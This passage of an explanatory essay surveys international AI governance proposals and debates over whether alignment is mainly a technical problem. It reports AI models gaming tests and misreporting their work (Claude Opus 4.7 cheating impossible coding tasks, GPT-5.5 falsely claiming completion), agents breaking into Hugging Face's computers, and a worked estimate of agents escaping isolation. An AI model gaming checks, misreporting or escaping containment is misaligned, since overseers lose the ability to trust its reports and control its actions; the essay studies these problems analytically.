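Bucknall and colleagues find a partial answer in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country may inspect the plane first or supply its own. Similarly, an AI inspectorate could install a device that records only how much computing a training run uses. A rival that helped design the device might build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the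 design and paying outsiders to find flaws. The device would also have to resist physical tampering, and research on tamper resistance is at an early stage.

A more drastic proposal would allow only one organisation to develop advanced AI. In a 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis describe a Multinational AGI Consortium, where AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its members would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI, but would still allow narrow systems built for specific tasks. Nobody inside the agreement would have to cut corners to beat a rival. But no competitor could offer a safer alternative if the consortium became careless, and a secret project outside it could gain an enormous advantage. The paper leaves aside whether states would agree to the plan.

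The nearest precedent is a failed proposal from 1946, when the United States suggested that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has much weaker powers, opened in 1957. A country leading in AI would face the same choice about when to give up its lead. No governments are known to be negotiating either an AI inspectorate or a consortium.

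### Research that rivals can share

Rival states need not wait for a new institution to work on some problems together. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in a given area would push AI capabilities forward, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or create an opening for sabotage. They apply these questions to four kinds of work:

| Area | Example | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
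| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn secrets, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or processors | A partner uses the equipment to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for false statements or hacking ability | Partners reveal weapons knowledge or ways to get more out of a model |

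They judge verification and protocols the easiest areas for cooperation, because verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made and protocols mostly record what all sides already know. How much a protocol reveals still depends on its details. For example, countries can agree on how to report a stolen model without revealing how they protect their own models.

Alignment training is harder to share because it can also make models more useful, as the 2017 method of training AI on human preferences did. A method that reliably stopped agents from cheating would probably make military agents more dependable too, so a government might not want its rival to have it, even though it could suffer if the rival's agents got out of control. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised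 use of nuclear weapons. The devices did not make the weapons more powerful, and American officials could explain them without revealing how the bombs worked. A technique that only stops a model from copying itself to outside computers might be shareable for the same reasons.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May meeting with participants from 13 countries, is more optimistic about evaluations. Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It counts some risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. The two views are compatible if rivals choose carefully which evaluations to share. For example, they could share tests of whether a model notices it is being tested, which reveal little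 about weapons, and be more cautious with tests of whether it can design a pathogen, which may reveal a great deal.

The document shows that researchers on both sides can agree on what to study, although it does not bind governments or the contributors' employers. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 Americans who publish on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign author. The Consensus also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Sharing good practices for isolating and monitoring agents may therefore reduce risk sooner than a joint research programme would.

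### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The main written commitments under President Trump date from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts, which establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by the end of November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announced terms do not specify when the channel will open, which incidents it covers or what each side must share.

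Officials have promised more in speeches and interviews. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

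Trump's remarks on regulating AI are mixed. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him on "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Yet at the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and in September he had told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Unwritten agreements between the two countries have a poor record. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) notes that several informal deals collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to.

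The incident channel is the most concrete result, but it depends on domestic institutions for information. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

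Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel with such a high threshold could keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but safety researchers would learn little from it. They would learn more if the governments also exchanged technical details of near misses.

A joint slowdown is much further off. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

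### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement when it chairs the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
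- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

So far these principles are only a British proposal, and other countries have not accepted any text. Burnham hopes that leaders will agree to the compact at their Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he acknowledges the world cannot wait that long to act. If the fastest timeline Wiblin cites is right, the leaders would sign months after the development they want to control.

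The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a big advantage over the network of institutes, but its 2019 AI principles are not binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI in terms of a race or rivalry. Turobov takes this as evidence that the G20 has built real cooperation. However, the race continued throughout those years, so the finding may instead reflect governments' readiness to sign cooperative statements that do not restrict them. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails, writing in September that AI needs only a strong and smart president.

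The technical work could matter sooner than the compact itself. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Other countries' institutes and auditors could start using good standards without waiting for the G20 governments to agree on the compact.

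## The objection that alignment is a technical problem

International agreements, audits and grants will achieve little if nobody can work out how to make a very capable AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Some alignment researchers think this missing knowledge is the main obstacle, and that better organisation cannot supply it. They argue that funders often cannot tell good alignment research from bad, and would have the same trouble if AI systems did the research. They also argue that some research takes many years however many people work on it, and that careful management cannot make up for a missing method.

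### Whether money can buy good research

In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a buyer without expertise cannot pick out the real experts, however much he is willing to pay. He discusses Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. In the same year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family from the disease by infecting them with cowpox, a milder illness. The king could have paid almost any price for this treatment, but many people were selling remedies and nobody had a standard way to test which ones worked. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth adds the example of Jeff Bezos. There is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would cure cancer within five years, but Bezos cannot distinguish anyone who knows it from the thousands who wrongly think they do.

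Suppose 100 groups apply to a fund, and five of them have an approach to alignment that could work. Its reviewers accept 80% of the good groups but also 40% of the others. The fund then supports 4 good groups and 38 others, so only about 10% of its grants go to good research. A richer fund could support all 100, but developers would still have to choose among their methods, and may judge them no better than the reviewers did. A lack of expertise in judging alignment work therefore hinders adoption as well as research.

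Better reviewing would help. *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) imagines a funder that talks with an applicant every day for a week instead of for an hour. If this let through only 10% of the weak groups, about 30% of the money would reach good ones. But reviewers would have to know what good alignment research looks like. One commenter on that post objects that the field does not yet know which questions to ask, so nobody can write its textbook or divide its problems into tasks for new staff. Another comment warns that large sums would then reward whatever looks good to funders. Someone else thinks rejections do more of this damage than the money does, because rejected applicants start copying what they believe funders like.

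Many buyers manage without expertise because checking work is often easier than doing it. Jonathan Paulson makes this point in the discussion of Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), noting that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself. Wentworth replies that successful clients mostly buy standard products or understand the work themselves. Wentworth's uncle, who cannot program, paid someone to write an app to track his septic business's customers, and it was a mess. Another commenter answers that the uncle could still see the app was slow and buggy. Wentworth agrees, but says his uncle would have needed to know how to program to pick a competent developer.

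A commenter called DirectedEvolution lists three conditions under which a buyer can do without expertise: anyone can tell whether the project succeeded, the buyer offers a credible reward, and some group is capable of the work. President Kennedy, for example, could have offered $500 million for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth agree that alignment currently fails the first condition. A bad solution can look convincing, and no event as obvious as a Moon landing will show everyone that a good one has worked.

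The reply about checking therefore holds for safety work whose results outsiders can test, such as isolating agents, but not yet for the central problem. But institutions can change what outsiders are able to test. Controlled trials made it much easier to compare medical treatments, and since 1962 US law has required drug makers to show in such trials that their products work. A modern head of state can buy good medicine without being a doctor because other people built this system. Building an equivalent for AI is harder, as the earlier example of a test for hidden objectives showed, but money and rules can help.

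### Whether hiring more people would help

*Have You Tried Hiring People?* (2022) records an argument about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked on the theory of alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, said MIRI had plenty of money and was desperate for more useful research. Other participants read its job advertisement and were not surprised that it had trouble hiring. The recommended path to a research post included attending a workshop, going to several local meetups and publishing new ideas on a forum, all before being hired. One participant estimated that a specialist recruitment firm would charge $50,000 to $100,000 per hire, a small sum compared with the money available.

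Kokotajlo also found the shortage puzzling, but offered some explanations. An expert has to read and check each new person's work, and experts' time is already scarce. Salaries seem to motivate few talented people to work on alignment. Researchers may also differ enormously in usefulness. He guessed, not very seriously, that the best are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, while the least able do more harm than good. He had also heard that Open Philanthropy once tried recruiting widely and failed.

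If researchers differ that much, it makes sense to search widely. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is exceptional. A field of 600 people drawn at random has a 45% chance of including at least one, and a field of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Someone must then recognise that person, which is Wentworth's problem again. One participant suggested that experts check a small random sample of the work and pay people according to its quality. This would give everyone a reason to do good work while saving the experts' time. But if the experts read only 10% of the papers, they would have a 90% chance of missing the best one.

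The evidence that money attracts people has improved since 2022. For example, the UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. Anthropic says it has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, so at least one large employer could use more people now. The 2025 headcount of 600 technical safety researchers was still only about a twentieth of the number of people working at the four developers in Olson's count. Nobody has tried making the field ten times larger, so nobody knows how well it would work.

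The kind of person to hire may also have changed. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of experiments, but that people are still needed to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which questions matter. Africa therefore wants funders to stop paying for extra implementation capacity. If Africa is right, hiring mainly programmers would do less for alignment now than in 2022.

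### Handing alignment research to AI

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI system to solve alignment will be in the client's position.

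Wentworth gives a deliberately crude example. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model produces text likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague studies the inside of the model and finds no sign of deception, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer was not a prediction of the plan's results. He expects real mistakes to be subtler. Trial and error will not correct them, because people cannot fix a failure they have not noticed.

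Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this argument much further in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard. Capabilities research has many quick tests of success. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and must judge what the results imply about the model. People are often bad at such judgements, and an AI system that learns from their approval will learn to make mistakes they do not catch.

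Combining the results is a fuzzy task too. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. But if all five rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats every test, the real chance that all five miss it is at least 10%. Each report could be accurate about its own test, and the combined estimate would still be too low by a factor of more than 300. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in automated research, because copies of the same model share their training and probably their blind spots.

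AI systems already make errors of this general kind, although people still catch many of them. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, according to figures collected by Bowkis and colleagues. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished the task.

Paulson's reply also applies here. He compares using an AI system's ideas to reading a paper from another laboratory, which may be wrong or even malicious but may also contain something useful. A review posted below Wentworth's essay adds that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, which the reviewer doubts is the case. But the reviewer would trust people with outsourcing only if they move one step at a time, think hard about each proposal and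 have strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

The evidence so far fits the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that Claude agents closed 97% of a measurable performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. Open-ended AI research has no such measure, and in a test described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that agents produced.

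DirectedEvolution argues that a method nobody can verify is no more trustworthy when people propose it than when AI systems do. This is mostly true, but Bowkis and colleagues have good reasons to think that errors by AI systems will be harder to find. An AI researcher might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model under test might read it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer who is used to human mistakes may not check for it. Very capable systems may also produce arguments that no person can follow.

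Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is somewhat reassured that other sciences have evaluation problems too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he notes that these problems also slow the automation of capabilities research, and that companies have commercial reasons to solve them. But he warns that the solutions may come too late, and that an error in another field may do much less harm than one in alignment research.

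So checking is a good answer to Wentworth for well-defined tasks, but a weak one for the final judgement that a very capable model is safe. Wentworth advises people who hope to hand over alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, because even partial knowledge helps them notice mistakes. Institutions can help by training people and paying them to spend months checking one result, though time may be short.

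### Research that takes years whoever does it

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, illustrates why time matters with an imaginary alignment problem that requires 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers could do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people would finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. Four people working in parallel could finish these pieces in 25 years, but 400 people could not finish them in ten.

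Some discoveries seem to work like this. Albert Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the final equations, and 100 assistants would probably not have got him there in a month. But Soares chose the 25 years as an illustration, and nobody has shown that alignment contains such a piece of work. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) asks whether the field needs 10 to 30 years of research that cannot be done in parallel, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a possible pause of ten years or more.

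Institutions can answer Soares by adding time, but the delays under serious discussion are far shorter than his argument calls for. Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay each new model by weeks rather than years. Companies may also have little time to give voluntarily. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer CA23, describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then spending its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

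A short delay can still be worthwhile when nobody knows how long the research will take. Suppose the slowest part is equally likely to take any length of time from 0 to 25 years, and dangerous systems will arrive in three years. The research then has a 12% chance of finishing first. One extra year raises this to 16%, an increase of a third, while one extra month adds only about 0.3 percentage points. If the research were certain to take 25 years, neither delay would let it finish first.

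AI could also shorten research that has to proceed in sequence. If a system can work through a long argument ten times as fast as a person, 25 years of such work would take two and a half. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that AI systems may develop better "research taste", or judgement about which ideas to pursue, much more quickly than people do. It also argues that some capabilities research, too, is hard to do in parallel, which could slow the arrival of dangerous systems. Alignment research probably benefits less from AI's speed, since people still have to check the fuzzy judgements. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith considers what happens if AI accelerates capabilities research but cannot do safety work. Developers would then have to hold capabilities back a great deal, or hope that alignment turns out to be easy.

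The reply therefore doesn't refute the argument about serial time, but the argument's strength depends on a number nobody knows. The argument also supports some institutions, because a government that could enforce a long pause would give researchers time, which is what they need most.

### Good management without a sufficient method

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how companies build it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which a company can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by running its tests, monitors and security well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei gives little argument for his claim that this will continue.

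The Hugging Face incident supports both of them. OpenAI could have prevented the attack with known measures, but those measures would not have removed the agents' tendency to cheat. Containment may also work less well against stronger agents.

Suppose an agent tries to escape in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and isolation stops all but 1 in 1,000 attempts. A company that runs 50,000 agents then has about a 5% chance of an escape. If a more capable model tries just as often but gets past the same isolation half the time, the company should expect 25 escapes. Better isolation might keep up for several generations of models, but at some point the company needs either models that don't try to escape or a limit on how capable its models become.

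Amodei relies on management but also wants to slow the growth of capabilities, so his position is more reasonable than Mowshowitz's label suggests. It still assumes that a modest slowdown will be enough.

Technical experts disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recalls a talk its author gave in early 2024, which described three ways a trained model could end up with the wrong goals. The author then put a 5–10% chance on catastrophic problems arising from larger initial training alone, and a 10–15% chance on later training accidentally favouring badly behaved "personas". Two years later, the author thought researchers had encountered the general problem and found some ways to reduce it, but had not yet encountered what was expected to make it hard. Success with current models is therefore limited evidence that good management will be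 enough for future ones.

### Whose aims a system should follow

The opposite objection is that a technical method would not solve alignment even if it worked perfectly. In the short talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) gives an economic reason. Suppose someone can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The owner's own risk of dying is about the same as from driving a few hundred kilometres, so a selfish owner would accept it. But with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If companies released 100,000 such systems with independent risks, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one killed everybody.

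Better alignment can make this worse for a while, which Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, because it does not do what they ask. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before its developer knows whether to trust it. A safety advance can similarly encourage recklessness in Stafford and colleagues' model. Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" for a related reason. It implies that paying the tax produces an aligned system, but some of the cost is for finding out whether the system is safe at all.

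Keeping people involved in decisions also puts a company at a disadvantage, and Krueger expects that disadvantage to grow. A company may take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI system that manages its own research could decide in milliseconds. No alignment method removes the commercial pressure to let the system decide, but an institution could remove it by requiring every competitor to keep people involved.

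Krueger also asks what would happen if everybody woke up 1,000 times smarter tomorrow, or if Sam Altman alone woke up a million times smarter. The first case resembles AI that faithfully serves every user. People would probably exploit weaknesses in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. The second resembles AI that faithfully serves its developer, which would give one company extreme power. A perfect method for making AI systems obey would allow either outcome.

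LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the same kind of argument with the principal-agent framework from economics. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent, who may do something else. For AI, LaCroix identifies three sources of failure:

- The objective in the system's training differs from what the principal wants.
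- The principal cannot see or verify what the system is doing.
- Different principals want different things.

Software that predicts crime has all three problems. Developers train it on arrests, which depend on where the police already patrol as well as on crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has twice as many patrols and twice as many arrests. The software directs more police there, they make more arrests, and the district looks even more dangerous in the data used to train the next version. The residents cannot inspect or correct the software, and the people who bought it may be satisfied. LaCroix concludes that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this, and that it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment.

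LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general and affect more people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a comparatively easy case because it has a narrow task that people can define precisely. A general assistant serves people with incompatible values, and training it on their average preferences hides the disagreement.

This shows that somebody has to decide whose aims count, a decision that cannot be made by experiment. It does not show that the technical problem is small, and LaCroix presents the argument as an addition to technical work. A parliament could hold a perfect vote on what an AI system should do and still have no way to make the system do it. Disagreement among principals also matters less for some dangers than for others. People argue about what an assistant should say about abortion, but OpenAI, Hugging Face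 and their customers all had reason to object to agents breaking into Hugging Face's computers, and almost nobody wants an AI system to kill them. Finding a way to prevent failures like these is harder than agreeing that they should be prevented.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, moves further from the technical meaning of alignment. He restates the alignment problem as getting a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, to support differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and holding back dangerous ones. On that definition, a subsidy for safety tools or a liability law is alignment work.

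### Institutional change and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think institutions will largely determine how quickly AI changes society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research nonprofit called STABL, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but say that people and organisations adapt more slowly. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They want institutions to reform such bottlenecks, and also value the stability institutions provide.

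They see alignment as only one of several defences, partly because advanced models will be widely available, including to people who want to misuse them. They would add work on controlling and monitoring misaligned systems, better protection for likely targets such as power grids, and resilience, which means limiting the damage when other defences fail. They call resilience the most neglected of these. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer, and it doesn't have to work out first whether a misaligned agent, a criminal or an ordinary software fault caused the outage.

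*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further and argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Wentworth and Soares would reject the premise. Resilience works when damage is limited and people can still repair it. A system much more capable than its opponents might attack the backup systems too, and might help its users get around slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues have a strong argument about present systems and misuse. Their wider claim depends on how far AI capabilities extend outside tasks with easily checked answers, where they see a "growing chasm" in performance. They plan to keep testing this, which is a better way to settle the matter than arguing about superintelligence in general.

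### Multiplying two probabilities

Much of the disagreement becomes clearer if we treat success as having two requirements. Researchers must find a sufficient alignment method in time, and developers must adopt it. Suppose the probability of finding a method in time is 0.2, and the probability that developers adopt it if it is found is 0.5. The chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The table shows how this chance changes if institutions raise the probability of adoption to 0.9, or if research doubles the probability of finding a method.

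| Chance of a method in time | Success with adoption at 0.5 | Success with adoption at 0.9 | Success if the chance of a method doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

In the first row, better adoption helps almost as much as doubling the chance of a method, and it may be much easier to achieve. In the second, better adoption adds less than one percentage point. So someone very pessimistic about the technical problem can agree that audits and liability would improve adoption and still have little interest in them.

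Doubling the chance of finding a method does not help the pessimist much either, because they need a far larger increase. A long delay is one way to get it. If researchers have a 2% chance of finding a method each year, they have a 33% chance of finding one within 20 years. If the chance of adoption is 50%, the chance of success is then about 17%, compared with 1% without the delay. Pessimism about the technical problem is therefore a reason to favour institutions that can enforce a long pause over those that only improve adoption.

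The two probabilities also affect each other. Developers are more likely to adopt a cheap method, and a method that nobody can recognise as sufficient may go unused among the 100 proposals in the funding example. Improving both probabilities raises the chance of success by more than the sum of the separate gains. If the chance of a method doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the chance of adoption rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of success rises from 0.10 to 0.36.

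Wentworth, Soares, Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree mainly about the first number and how much money, AI and time can raise it. One commenter on the post about technical philosophy guessed that Anthropic's leaders put the risk from misalignment at about a fifth of the commenter's own estimate. If the commenter's estimate were 25%, the leaders' would be 5%, and they could reasonably choose different strategies even if they agreed about everything else. Better experiments could narrow this gap. Krueger's billion-dollar example concerns the second number, because it explains why a developer might not pay for safety. The Hugging Face incident is also evidence about the second number.

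Kapoor and colleagues would dispute the assumption that society needs a sufficient method to avoid disaster. If resilience and other defences prevented catastrophe in half the cases where alignment failed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first row would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. This disagreement is also about a number, in this case how often those defences would work against very capable systems.

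LaCroix, Nielsen and Krueger, in the Altman example, ask what should count as success. If developers adopted a method that made AI systems do exactly what the developers want, those systems would be aligned under the definition of Guest and colleagues. LaCroix would still ask what happens to the people whose interests the developers ignored. One could add a third requirement, that the public finds the developers' aims acceptable, and give it a probability of 0.6, which would lower the combined probability from 0.18 to about 0.11. But people would first have to agree on what "acceptable" means, and better alignment research cannot settle that for them.
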